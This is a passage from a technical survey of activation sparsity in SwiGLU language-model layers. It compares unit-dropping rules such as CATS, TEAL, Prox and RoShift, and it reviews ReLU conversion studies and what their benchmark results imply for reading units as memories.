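We can measure the effective sparsity of a trained SwiGLU layer by setting small unit values to zero while the model runs, without changing its weights, and checking how much performance drops. Most researchers who have measured it wanted faster models. When a model writes text for a single user, it spends most of the time moving weights from memory to the processor, so not loading the weights of zeroed units speeds it up. These researchers have tried many rules for choosing which units to zero, and at the same loss of performance some rules zero twice as many units as others.

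### Cutting by gate output

CATS, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses gate outputs to choose which units to skip. The user picks the share of units to drop, say 50%, and runs the unmodified model on 500 samples of text. For each layer, the method records the absolute gate outputs, |SiLU(g)|, and sets a fixed cutoff at the value that 50% of them fall below. The model then computes every gate output, sets those whose absolute values are below the cutoff to zero, and skips the corresponding up weights and output vectors. Because it still uses all the gate weights, dropping half the units saves only a third of the layer's multiplications.

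Lee and colleagues tested the rule, without retraining, on eight sets of multiple-choice and yes/no questions, mostly about common sense, science and reading. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Change to the model | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 65.9 |
| 50% of units dropped | 68.9 | 64.3 |
| 70% dropped | 67.1 | 61.4 |
| 90% dropped | 43.7 | 47.6 |
| SiLU replaced by ReLU | 32.3 | 35.3 |

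Random guessing would score about 34% on these tasks, so replacing SiLU with ReLU outright leaves the model near chance. But ReLU changes the positive gate outputs as well as removing the negative ones. A gate input of 1, for example, gives 0.73 with SiLU and 1 with ReLU. The drop in scores therefore does not by itself show that the negative outputs matter. Retraining can recover much of the loss.

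The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With 70% of its units dropped, Llama 2 7B lost only 2 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, but 12 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts.

### Cutting at every matrix

In models like Llama, each transformer block consists of one attention layer and one feed-forward layer, with seven weight matrices in total. TEAL, the method of Liu and colleagues, sets small entries to zero in each matrix's input vector. The matrix of output vectors takes the unit values as input, so there TEAL drops units according to the absolute value of h. The gate and up matrices take the layer's input, and setting some of its entries to zero makes every g and u slightly wrong but doesn't drop any units. A TEAL sparsity of 50% therefore means that half the weights across all the blocks are skipped,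 not that half the units are dropped.

Setting values to zero does more harm at some of the seven matrices than at others, so TEAL searches for a good way to divide the sparsity among them within each block. It starts with no sparsity, tests a small increase at each matrix, keeps the increase that changes the block's output least, and repeats until the block reaches the target. Ten text samples are enough, and the search takes less than an hour on one A100 GPU for Llama 3 8B.

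On WikiText, that model's perplexity was 5.87 without cuts, 6.21 at 40% sparsity, 6.67 at 50% and 9.06 at 65%. Larger models did no better on this measure. At 65%, the perplexity of Llama 3 70B more than doubled, from 2.93 to 6.29. On a set of six tasks, however, the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 tolerated more cutting than the smaller ones. In the same WikiText comparison, CATS gave Llama 3 8B a perplexity of 6.78 at 25% and about 76,000 at 40%. Part of the reason is that CATS can skip weights in only two of the seven matrices, so, given the model's dimensions, it has to drop about 74% of the units to skip 40% of the weights. Yet when *Prox* tested CATS on Llama 3 8B with 75% of the units dropped, perplexity rose only from 7.1 to 17.4. That is still a bad result, but the gap between 17 and 76,000 suggests that implementation details matter a great deal, so the larger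 figure is poor evidence about the rule itself.

### Four units and three rules

The gate output is only one of the two factors in h, so ranking units by gate output can give a different order than ranking them by the size of h. In a made-up example, a layer has four units and we may keep two.

| Unit | g | SiLU(g) | u | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.86 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| B | 2 | 1.76 | −2 | −3.52 |
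| C | −1 | −0.27 | 9 | −2.42 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 0.36 |

The CATS rule keeps units A and B, which have the largest gate outputs, even though A's up value is so small that A contributes almost nothing. It drops unit C, which has a large up value, because C's gate is nearly closed. Ranking by the absolute value of h keeps B and C instead. B and C account for 99% of the layer's squared size, compared with 68% for A and B.

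Both rules keep unit B, although its value is strongly negative. The CATS rule depends on the size of the gate output and not on the sign of u, and the other rule does not depend on the sign of h. The remaining units still add their value vectors on some tokens and may subtract them on others, so neither rule makes a SwiGLU layer more like a ReLU layer in this respect.

A third rule, top-k on the signed values, keeps the k largest numbers, so it ranks −3.52 below 0.29. Here it keeps D and A, which hold about 1% of the squared size, and drops the two units that matter. Signed and absolute top-k are the same in a ReLU layer, where no value is negative, so it is easy to carry the signed version over to a gated layer by mistake. If a layer's values are symmetric around zero, signed top-k retains at most half of the squared size as long as it keeps only positive values.

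### How much thirteen models tolerate

CATS and TEAL set thresholds and count sparsity in their own ways, which makes it hard to compare models. Szatkowski and colleagues instead compared critical sparsity, the highest sparsity at which a model retains at least 99% of its accuracy. Their rule keeps the same share of the summed absolute value of the activations in every layer and needs no calibration text. They measured 13 pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5 families. Gemma uses GEGLU, and the others use SwiGLU. They averaged accuracy over nine tasks, including TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge.

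They applied the rule separately to the gate outputs, the up values and the unit values. Setting any of these to zero removes the unit's contribution, so all three tests drop whole units and differ only in how they rank them. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the average number of units left per layer when the ranking uses h.

| Model | Units per layer | Critical sparsity, ranked by h | By gate output | By up value | Units left, ranked by h |
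|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50% | 23% | 33% | 3,440 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 69% | 42% | 42% | 4,690 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74% | 53% | 42% | 5,570 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 44% | 27% | 29% | 4,550 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 52% | 28% | 31% | 6,900 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4,864 | 47% | 17% | 29% | 2,600 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13,824 | 72% | 48% | 52% | 3,920 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27,648 | 66% | 40% | 52% | 9,490 |

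The unit values tolerated the most cutting in all 13 models. In Llama 3.1 8B, ranking by h allowed nearly twice as many dropped units as ranking by gate output. Surprisingly, cutting by gate output had the lowest critical sparsity in a majority of the models, below even cutting coordinates of the layer's input. If the size of u predicts a unit's importance just as well as the size of the gate output does, then both branches help select the units, even though the name "gate" suggests that the gate branch selects them and the up branch only supplies an amount. This means we can't treat the gate weights alone as the unit's key in the memory reading.

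Critical sparsity rises clearly with model size in Gemma and more weakly in Llama. The trend is irregular in Qwen2.5, where the 3B model reaches 71% and the 7B model 61%. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute this to the uneven way the Qwen models grow in depth and width. Noise may also contribute, since a 1% relative loss from 60% accuracy is only 0.6 percentage points.

But the larger models also have more units, and the number kept usually grows too. Gemma 3 27B drops a much larger share of its units than Gemma 3 1B but keeps about 2,100 more per layer. The ReLU-based T5 of Li and colleagues, by contrast, had about 83 active units per layer. Explaining one token in Llama 3.1 8B by listing the active memories would take roughly 6,900 entries for each of 32 layers.

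The choice of vector mattered more than the rule for deciding which of its values to set to zero. Keeping a fixed number of the largest values gave almost the same curves as keeping enough of them to make up a fixed share of the vector's total absolute size. Keeping every value above a fixed fraction of the largest one sometimes did worse, presumably because one extreme value can push the cutoff too high for the others.

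After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, critical sparsity for h rose from 74% to 84% in Gemma 3 27B and from 52% to 62% in Llama 3.1 8B, but it fell in four of the six Qwen2.5 models, by 11 points in the 3B model. Szatkowski and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has 128 small feed-forward networks and uses eight of them per token. Many values were dispensable even inside these experts, so ranking units can add to the sparsity that comes from using only a few experts.

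### Diffusion models

LLaDA-8B, the diffusion model that fills in masked words over many steps, tolerated even higher sparsity than ordinary models. Its average critical sparsity for h was 68% on its own set of ten tasks, against 52% for Llama 3.1 8B on the other set. The difference in tasks exaggerates LLaDA's advantage, which Szatkowski and colleagues describe as slight on the three tasks that appear in both sets. They suggest that a model trained to recover text from a corrupted version may cope better with the noise from dropped units. Individual results are imprecise. For example, the 81% on HumanEval comes from 164 programming problems, where a 1% loss is at most one problem.

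Diffusion models also let researchers track how the selected units change while the model works on the same text. Szatkowski and colleagues chose a new set of units at every step and measured the overlap between two sets as the number of units in both divided by the number in either. The overlap between neighbouring steps stayed fairly constant, while the overlap with the first step fell quickly. The share of units in use hardly changed, at around 20%, so the units themselves can change substantially even when the level of sparsity is stable. They concluded that a model couldn't safely reuse the set from one step at the next, except perhaps in the earliest layers.

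### Estimating the unit values first

If ranking by h works best, the direct method is to compute h and drop the small values, but computing h takes two thirds of the layer's work. In the *Prox* paper, Liu and colleagues first ignored this computation to measure how well the ideal rule would perform. With exact unit values and 70% of the units dropped, perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tried. This result is probably the best single estimate of effective sparsity in current SwiGLU models, because the test did not sparsify the attention layers or the layer inputs.

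Prox approximates this ideal in two stages. It first roughly estimates every unit value, using only the larger entries of the layer's input and a compressed 4-bit copy of the gate and up weights, and drops units whose estimate falls below a cutoff. It then computes the remaining units exactly with the original weights. The estimates are often quite inaccurate, but selection depends only on their approximate order. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the estimated and exact rankings agreed on 82% of the selected units.

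*Prox* measures sparsity as the share of feed-forward computation saved, after subtracting the computation needed for the estimates, so 70% sparsity means dropping about 77% of the units. At that level, the average score of Qwen3-14B on six tasks fell from 77.9 to 74.8, compared with 70.3 with TEAL. Mistral 7B fell from 71.1 to 67.5. Scores fell more for smaller models, with Qwen3-4B dropping from 71.1 to 58.7. Prox beat TEAL on all ten models at both 60% and 70% sparsity. Text generation was up to twice as fast as in the unmodified model.

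In tests by Liu and colleagues, COUNTDOWN, which ranks units by the size of u instead of the gate output, scored higher than CATS in all 30 matched tests. This fits the study by Szatkowski and colleagues, in which the gate performed poorly. When Liu and colleagues skipped the second stage and used the rough estimates as the actual unit values, the score of Qwen3-8B at 70% fell from 68.6 to 44.3. The model therefore needs fairly precise values for the large units, and identifying those units is not enough. This fits poorly with a picture in which a key simply matches or doesn't.

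### Setting a budget from the weights

*ActTail* (Hou, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets small input entries to zero at every matrix, as TEAL does, but chooses how many differently. It bases the choice on the weights, without running text through the model. For each matrix W, the researchers compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions, and fit a power law to the largest ones. In a matrix with a small exponent, a few directions dominate, which they take as a sign of more learned structure, so they set fewer of its inputs to zero. The method then keeps a fixed number of the largest entries in each input vector.

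Llama 2 13B had a WikiText perplexity of 4.57 with no activations set to zero. With ActTail it was 5.14 at 60% sparsity, 6.25 at 70% and 17.76 at 80%, against 5.15, 6.88 and 29.66 with uniform sparsity. The advantage is large only at 80%, where the model is already badly damaged. To justify ActTail's rule, Hou and colleagues prove that matrices with small exponents need more of their input, but they assume that the variances of the input coordinates fall off at a rate set by the exponent, which is most of what the proof needed to establish.

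### A different value for "off"

The most interesting of the recent methods questions whether zero is the right value for an inactive unit. Song, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *RoShift*, observed that the gate outputs of a SwiGLU unit often cluster around a value other than zero. They compute each unit's median gate output, mᵢ, from sample text, and rank units by the distance of the gate output from that median. The layer's output splits exactly into two parts:

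Σᵢ (SiLU(gᵢ) − mᵢ) uᵢvᵢ + Σᵢ mᵢuᵢvᵢ

RoShift drops units from the first sum only. The second sum contains no activation function, and each uᵢ is a dot product with the layer's input, so the sum equals the input multiplied by one fixed matrix. This matrix can be computed in advance, and applying it to each token takes a modest amount of computation.

Suppose a unit's median gate output is −0.2, and on some token its gate output is −0.21 and its up value is 5. Its unit value is −1.05, which a magnitude cutoff might well keep. RoShift drops the unit because its gate output is only 0.01 from the median, but the fixed matrix still contributes the unit's value vector multiplied by −1.0 (−0.2 × 5). The error in that multiplier is 0.05, compared with 1.05 if the unit value were simply set to zero.

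RoShift also rotates the residual stream so that a few coordinates carry more of the signal, and takes the lengths of the weight vectors into account when cutting inputs. On Llama 3.1 8B with 60% sparsity, the average score on 11 tasks was 41.3 for plain cutting by magnitude, 51.8 with the shift added, and 57.1 for the full method, against 63.9 without any cuts. The rotation and weight-aware ranking without the shift reached only 44.9, so most of the gain in these tests comes from the shift, which chooses a better off value. With sparsity levels tuned for each layer, Song and colleagues report averages across five models of 62.5 at 50% sparsity and 60.7 at 60%, compared with 60.9 and 57.4 for TEAL and 64.1 for the unmodified models.

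This changes the meaning of "effective sparsity". RoShift discards a unit's departure from its usual gating, so a unit it drops may still add or subtract a sizeable multiple of its value vector. Many SwiGLU units seem to act much of the time as scaled-down linear units, with no resting state in which they contribute nothing, which would make them a poor fit for the description of a memory slot.

### Predicting zeros in converted models

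*SVDP* (Serbin, Koshkin and colleagues, 2026) reaches higher sparsity, but on models that other teams have already retrained with ReLU gates, not on unmodified SwiGLU models. In the retrained models, about 90% of the unit values are exactly zero. The method predicts which values will be zero before computing them. It replaces the gate matrix with an approximation that takes much less computation, the product of two thin matrices, and gives each unit its own threshold. When setting the thresholds, it weights each mistake by the square of the unit value times the squared length of the unit's output vector, because a small value can matter when its vector is long.

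On SparseQwen2-7B, the method made text generation 1.85 times as fast and lowered the average score from 65.8 to 65.1. The loss comes from units wrongly predicted to be zero, since skipping a unit that is exactly zero doesn't change the output. The result shows how much easier it is to skip units once a model has exact zeros, but we can infer little from it about how many units could be skipped in an unconverted SwiGLU model.

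### Why the surviving units need not be separate memories

A model can still work with 70% of its unit values set to zero, but the rule selects which values to drop separately for each token. A unit dropped on one token may be essential on the next, so the model's knowledge is not confined to a fixed 30% of its units.

Serbin and colleagues compared choosing units once per prompt with choosing them for every token, using a Llama 2 7B model converted to ReLU gates. GRIFFIN, an older method, picks units by their activity on the prompt and keeps that set for the whole answer. When it dropped half the units, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 62.9% to 35.7%. SVDP, which chooses again for every token, scored 62.7% while using far fewer units at each step. This suggests that the units that can be skipped on individual tokens can't all be dropped for the whole answer without losing accuracy.

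A model may also tolerate the removal of small values that contribute meaningfully to a layer's output. Under the ideal Laplace distribution, the smallest 70% of unit values hold about 12% of the squared size. If the value vectors are equally long and roughly perpendicular, dropping these units changes the layer's output by about 35% of its length, since the square root of 0.12 is about 0.35. That change is not negligible, yet perplexity rose by less than 3% in most models in the exact test in *Prox*. Some of the tolerance must come from the rest of the network. The residual stream still carries the output of every earlier layer, and errors in unrelated directions partly cancel. If 10,000 dropped units each contribute a vector of length 0.01, the total error has length 100 when all the vectors point the same way, but only about 1 when they point in unrelated directions. With mixed signs,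 even units with similar value vectors can offset one another.

The selection rule also gives no evidence about what the remaining units do, because it ranks units only by the size of their values. A layer that spread every fact over hundreds of units would pass as easily as one that kept each fact in its own unit, if their unit values had the same long-tailed distribution. Telling these layers apart requires evidence about individual units, such as whether one unit's value follows a single recognisable pattern.

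### What the benchmarks can miss

An accuracy loss below 1% can't guarantee that the rest of a model's behavior is intact, and critical sparsity relies on that kind of measurement. Gemma 3 12B shows the problem most clearly. With 60% sparsity under Prox, its average score on the six tasks fell only from 77.9 to 77.5, but its perplexity on WikiText rose from 7.4 to 946. At that perplexity, it had largely lost the ability to predict ordinary text, though it could apparently still rank a few answer options and solve school mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues report the discrepancy without explaining it, and none of their other nine models shows anything comparable.

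A loss of factual recall seems especially easy to miss. In the GRIFFIN test, the model lost 27 points on TriviaQA, where it has to produce a name or a date, but less than 3 points on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Its programming and arithmetic scores also fell sharply. The drops may have been larger on these tasks because the model had to write an answer instead of picking one.

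There is less evidence for unconverted SwiGLU models. Hou and colleagues report that with ActTail at 70% sparsity, Mistral 7B fell from 62.7% to 33.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, but only from 80.6% to 73.2% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. Llama 2 7B fell from 45.8% to 27.4% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. The individual scores are more reliable than the printed averages, since the six scores for Llama 2 7B average 49.6, not the stated 58.1. ActTail also cuts the inputs of the attention matrices, so lost units are only part of the cause of these drops.

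The results for LLaDA don't show that knowledge is especially sensitive to sparsity. The model tolerated 69% sparsity in its unit values on MMLU, 56% on the harder ARC questions, and least on WinoGrande, which tests pronoun resolution more than facts. However, these tests mix common facts with obscure ones. If a few units stored a fact that comes up once in a million tokens, setting them to zero when that fact was needed would hardly affect perplexity or an average score, even though a dedicated memory slot would make most sense for such rare facts.

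## Converting trained SwiGLU models to ReLU

When Lee and colleagues replaced SiLU with ReLU in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B without retraining, both models scored close to chance. Further training recovers most of the lost performance and produces a model in which many unit values are exactly zero. This procedure, often called ReLUfication, usually takes a few percent as many tokens as the original training. *Spark Transformer* (2025) places it between methods that build in sparsity from the start of training and methods that impose it on a trained model without further training.

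### One unit under three activation functions

A gated layer multiplies two numbers, so there are two places to put a ReLU. The simplest conversion replaces the SiLU on the gate input g and leaves the up value u alone, which turns SwiGLU into ReGLU. Song, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Turbo Sparse*, put a second ReLU on the up value. With their function, dReLU, the unit value is

h = max(0, g) · max(0, u)

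The table shows the same unit under all three functions, for each combination of signs.

| g | u | SwiGLU | ReGLU | dReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.64 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −2.64 | −3 | 0 |
| −2 | 1.5 | −0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −1.5 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

ReGLU restores the exact zeros, but its unit values can still be positive or negative, as the −3 in the second row shows. dReLU is nonzero only in the first row, where its value is positive, so it restores both the zeros and the single sign. Its units fit the memory interpretation about as well as those of the old ReLU layer, except that each key has two parts and the input must match both.

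The second row also shows why dReLU is a more drastic change than ReGLU. Switching from SwiGLU to ReGLU changes each of the four values by 0.36, while switching to dReLU sets the −2.64 to zero. About half the up values in a layer are negative, so the second ReLU immediately removes about half of what the open gates contributed.

Which half it removes is partly arbitrary, because flipping the signs of a SwiGLU unit's up weights and value vector together doesn't change the layer's output. If we did this to the unit in the second row, its up value would be 1.5 and dReLU would keep the unit. The swap can therefore keep one unit and zero out another that made the same contribution to the layer's output. One could choose the better sign for each unit beforehand, but Yixin Song and colleagues describe a direct substitution.

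### Swapping the gate function

In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) replaced the activation function with ReLU in Llama 7B, which has SwiGLU layers, and Falcon 7B, which has GELU and no gate. They then trained each model further on 30 billion tokens of web text. The share of activations that were exactly zero rose from 0% to 62% in Llama and from 1% to 94% in Falcon.

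The gap between the two models existed before the conversion. Mirzadeh and colleagues plotted the inputs to the activation function, which in Llama are the gate inputs, and found that further training hardly changed their distribution. Nearly all of Falcon's inputs were already negative, while a considerable share of Llama's were positive. The share of negative inputs in the original model is therefore a fair predictor of the converted model's sparsity.

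This suggested a way to get more zeros from Llama. If many gate inputs g lie just above zero, replacing ReLU(g) with ReLU(g − b), where b is a positive number, turns those below b into zeros. With b = 1, a gate input of 3 gives 2, and one of 0.8 gives 0. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose b = 1 because about 95% of Llama's gate inputs were below it. They report that this shifted ReLU stayed much sparser than plain ReLU during training and ended with similar accuracy.

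Other researchers gained much less sparsity from the shift. In *ProSparse*, Song, Han and colleagues (2024) tuned b for the best performance on Llama 2 7B and settled on 0.1, which gave 70% zeros, compared with 66% for plain ReLU. Their smaller shift explains part of the difference. Sparsity also changed during their training, whereas Mirzadeh and colleagues had seen it hold steady.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried adding a ReLU after each normalization step, which rescales the residual stream before it enters a layer. This puts zeros in the layer's input, so the computer can also skip parts of the attention, gate and up matrices. In Llama, 67% of the feed-forward layer's input became zero, while the share of zeros among the hidden units rose only from 62% to 65%. Computation per token fell from 6.6 billion operations in the original model to 4.8 billion with the ReLU gate and 2.9 billion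 with the extra ReLUs. The extra ReLUs also mean that the stream's coordinates are no longer interchangeable, because a ReLU acts on each one separately.

Mirzadeh and colleagues studied OPT 6.7B, an ungated model trained with ReLU from the start, and found that about 3% of its units are active on a given token. After 150 tokens of text, about half the units were still unused, whereas only about 1% would be if the active 3% were chosen at random for each token. Neighbouring tokens evidently share many active units. We would expect this if units respond to the topic of a passage, but it would also happen if some units were active on most texts and others on very few.

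### Raising a penalty in stages

Chenyang Song and colleagues began with the same swap to ReGLU, then added a penalty on active units to the training loss. The penalty is a number λ times the sum of the absolute unit values across all layers. A unit with an open gate contributes λ · g · |u|. The slope of this term with respect to g is λ · |u|, which does not shrink as g approaches zero, so the penalty keeps pushing g down until the gate closes. The unit value is then zero and the push stops. The penalty also pushes u towards zero, but u has no flat region to hold it there, so the lasting zeros come from closed gates. Values of −3 and 3 receive the same penalty, so nothing in the method makes the signs uniform.

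For Llama 2 7B, λ was zero for the first 10.5 billion tokens. It was then held at a small constant value before rising smoothly, first to 0.05 and then to 0.2. The whole schedule took 34.6 billion tokens. The slow rise seems to matter, because with λ fixed at 0.1 the model became almost as sparse but its average score was 2.1 points lower. Finally, Chenyang Song and colleagues set gate inputs between 0 and 0.01 to zero, which raised the sparsity from 88.1% to 89.3%. Unlike the shifted ReLU, this higher threshold leaves larger gate inputs unchanged.

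They found that the final sparsity depends mainly on the last value of λ. For sufficiently large λ, their fitted curve is

sparsity in percent ≈ 100 − exp(3.49 − 1.76 · λ^0.30)

which gives 84% at λ = 0.05 and 89% at λ = 0.2. The number of active units per token is therefore partly the researcher's choice, and we shouldn't take it as a count of the memories a token needs.

The share of zeros also depends heavily on the text. The converted 7-billion-parameter model had 84% zeros on Wikipedia and 98% on a collection of multiple-choice questions. Of the 11,008 units in each layer, about 1,700 were active on Wikipedia and about 180 on the questions. Chenyang Song and colleagues suggest that this is because text in a fixed format draws on a narrower range of knowledge.

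### Why a second ReLU adds zeros

Yixin Song and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with two ReLU-gated versions of it to find out what limited earlier conversions. They report a sparsity of 40% for the original, 67% for ReluLLaMA (a public conversion with a plain ReLU gate), and 71% for a version with a shifted ReLU. SwiGLU produces almost no exact zeros, so the 40% presumably includes values below some small cutoff, and the rise in exact zeros was larger than the change from 40% to 67% suggests.

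They then plotted the gate and up branches separately. The conversion had changed the gate outputs, but the up values had the same distribution as before, with many below zero. Under dReLU, each negative up value sets its unit's output to zero.

If 67% of gates are closed and half of the open ones have a negative up value, the second ReLU would turn off another 16.5% of the units, for a total of about 84%. The dReLU version of Mistral 7B reached 90%, so either Mistral's gates were closed more often to begin with or retraining turned off more units. The second explanation is plausible because a dReLU unit gets a learning signal only on tokens where both g and u are positive, while a ReGLU unit gets one whenever its gate is open. Yixin Song and colleagues did not separate these effects.

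A ReGLU unit with an open gate and an up value of −1.5 contributes as much as one with an up value of 1.5. The description of negative up values as an untapped source of sparsity is therefore a little misleading. The second ReLU, on the up values, removes these negative contributions, and the rest of the network has to make up for them or do without them.

A small experiment suggests that a model trained without negative unit values does not need them. Yixin Song and colleagues trained two models with 300 million parameters from scratch on 5 billion tokens, one with dReLU (final training loss 3.154) and one with SwiGLU (3.146). They then dropped the units with the smallest absolute values and measured perplexity on WikiText-2.

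| Share of units dropped | dReLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.45 | 28.48 |
| 50% | 28.45 | 28.62 |
| 80% | 28.45 | 36.28 |
| 85% | 28.65 | 48.55 |
| 90% | 29.19 | 112.36 |

The dReLU model's perplexity stays the same when up to 80% of its units are set to zero, presumably because at least that many were already zero. The SwiGLU model tolerates losing half its units but not four fifths. So with about a fifth of its units active, a dReLU model of this size can predict text as well as a SwiGLU model.

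However, the comparison doesn't include a ReGLU model, so it can't show how much of the sparsity comes from the second ReLU. Comparing the conversions doesn't isolate its effect either, because they also differ in starting model, data and training length. *ProSparse* reached 89% zeros in Llama 2 7B with a ReLU on the gate alone, so the second ReLU isn't necessary for high sparsity. For interpreting individual units, the main benefit of the second ReLU is that it makes all activations nonnegative.

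### What the conversions cost

All the gated models in the table had almost no exact zeros before conversion. The average scores come from different sets of tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Starting model | Tokens of further training | Exact zeros after | Average score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReLU Strikes Back*, ReLU gate | Llama 7B | 30 billion | 62% | 68.4, 67.1 |
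| *ReLU Strikes Back*, with ReLU after normalization | Llama 7B | 50 billion | 65% | 68.4, 66.4 |
| *ReLU Strikes Back*, no gate | Falcon 7B | 30 billion | 94% | 66.8, 65.2 |
| *ProSparse* | Llama 2 7B | 35 billion | 89% | 38.0, 38.5 |
| *ProSparse* | Llama 2 13B | 134 billion | 89% | 44.1, 44.9 |
| *ProSparse* | MiniCPM-1B | 473 billion | 88% | 44.4, 44.7 |
| *Turbo Sparse* | Mistral 7B | 150 billion | 90% | 61.6, 63.7 |
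| *Turbo Sparse* | Mixtral 47B | 150 billion | 85% | 69.3, 71.8 |

The figure for Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, is the share of zeros inside each expert it uses. MiniCPM's token count is high because it includes a long final phase copied from the model's original training.

Five of the eight averages rose, but this isn't evidence that ReLU improved the models, because conversion also involves more training on new data. For *ProSparse*, that data included instructions and multiple-choice questions. The *ProSparse* paper provides a better comparison by also training a version of Llama 2 7B with a plain ReLU gate and no penalty. After 34.6 billion tokens, that version averaged 41.4 with 66% zeros, while the penalized model averaged 38.5 with 89% zeros. The penalty therefore lowered the average, but training on 89 billion tokens with a slower rise in the penalty shrank the gap from 2.9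 points to 0.9.

The averages also hide large changes on individual tests. The converted Llama 2 7B rose from 11% to 16% on HumanEval, a programming test, but fell from 76% to 63% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which always answering yes would also score about 63%. ReluLLaMA-7B lost only 0.3 points on average, but fell from 13.0% to 5.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

In *Turbo Sparse*, the gains come from two of the six tests. Yixin Song and colleagues finished the training with instruction data that included mathematical word problems, and GSM8K scores rose by about 10 points in both models. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 2.6 points for Mistral and 8.1 for Mixtral. The average on the other four tests fell by 0.6 points for Mistral and 0.8 for Mixtral. *Turbo Sparse* has no comparison with a SwiGLU model given the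 same extra training, so dReLU may lower scores by more than these figures show.

*ReLU Strikes Back* reports less favorable results, but they are easier to interpret because Mirzadeh and colleagues used ordinary web text. Llama lost 1.3 points on average. The paper lists a drop from 69.9% to 55.2% on HellaSwag, but the first number is probably a misprint, since the printed average fits only if Llama scored about 56% before conversion. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell only from 49.9% to 49.6%, so factual recall seems to survive conversion, at least at 62% sparsity. Mirzadeh and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama with SiLU, GELU and ReLU gates, and all three versions scored between 34% and 36% on MMLU.

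The sparsity figures describe only the hidden units. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) points out that the zeros in *Turbo Sparse* affect only the matrix of output vectors, while most of the model's other matrices remain dense. *Turbo Sparse*, which uses a small network to predict the inactive units, reports that the converted Mistral uses 2.5 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token. That is more than a third of the model, even though only a tenth of the hidden units are active.

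### Preparing a model for the switch

Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, prepared models for ReLU during the original training. They trained gated models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 47 and 80 billion tokens. When a gate input was negative, the layer chose at random between SiLU and ReLU, so the model adapted to both. For the last 5% of the training steps, it used only ReLU. The up values had no activation function, so the finished model was a ReGLU model with signed unit values.

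| Gate function during training | Validation loss, 1.5B | Validation loss, 3B | Exact zeros, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU throughout | 2.122 | 1.974 | almost 0% |
| ReLU throughout | 2.161 | 2.043 | 95% |
| Random (SiLU 30% of the time), then ReLU | 2.138 | 1.992 | 89% |

The random mixture closed about 60% of the gap between ReLU and SiLU in the smaller model and 74% in the larger one. On 12 benchmarks, the larger model averaged 50.9% with the mixture, 51.5% with SiLU and 48.6% with ReLU. The final ReLU phase was essential, since switching the smaller model to ReLU for testing without it gave a loss of 2.305. Training with plain SiLU before the ReLU phase produced 80% zeros, but Lomeli and colleagues did not consider the resulting model competitive.

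They also tested combinations of SiLU and ReLU. With SiLU for negative gate inputs and ReLU for positive ones, the smaller model's loss was 2.124, almost the same as with SiLU throughout. The opposite combination gave 2.151, close to the loss with ReLU throughout. ReLU's disadvantage therefore comes almost entirely from how it handles negative gate inputs. Yet the models that ended with a ReLU phase kept more than half of SiLU's advantage, even though they had no negative gate outputs left. Much of the benefit seems to come from SiLU's slope below zero, which lets a closed unit keep learning, and less from the small negative outputs themselves.

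The gate weights support this explanation. In the model trained with ReLU throughout, a large fraction of the gate-weight vectors had shrunk to less than a thousandth of the average length. Lomeli and colleagues call these units dead, and models that used SiLU first had almost none. So ReLU's 95% sparsity partly reflects units that the model never uses. If the layer is read as a memory, a dead unit is an empty slot rather than a slot whose key failed to match, but both count equally towards sparsity.

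Work on conversion continued in 2026, though often as a smaller part of other work. *λ-GELU* (2026) makes the switch more gradually. After the first quarter of training, it steadily sharpens the activation function until it is close to ReLU, then substitutes ReLU without updating the weights again. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) avoids conversion by using ReLU gates and a sparsity penalty from the start of training.

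### Whether conversion keeps the original units

The active units in a converted model might be the ones that already had large activations in the original SwiGLU model, with ReLU setting the rest to zero, or retraining might have reorganized the units. Only in the first case would interpretations of the converted model's units also apply to the original.

Some evidence suggests that a converted model stays close to the original. The gate inputs that Mirzadeh and colleagues plotted kept their distribution, and accuracy recovered quickly with a low learning rate. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues found something similar when they converted three small networks without gates from GELU to ReLU with one pass through the training data. The share of negative inputs to the activation function rose from 63% to 70% in a simple network, stayed at 58% in a ResNet image classifier,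 and rose from 71% to 74% in a vision transformer. They conclude that conversion barely changes the weights.

But a stable distribution of gate inputs doesn't mean that individual units are stable. Suppose one unit's gate opens only on text about sport and another's only on text about cooking. If retraining swapped their roles, the histogram of gate inputs would look the same. An exact swap is unlikely because training starts from the old weights, but smaller changes across thousands of units would be just as hard to see in the histogram.

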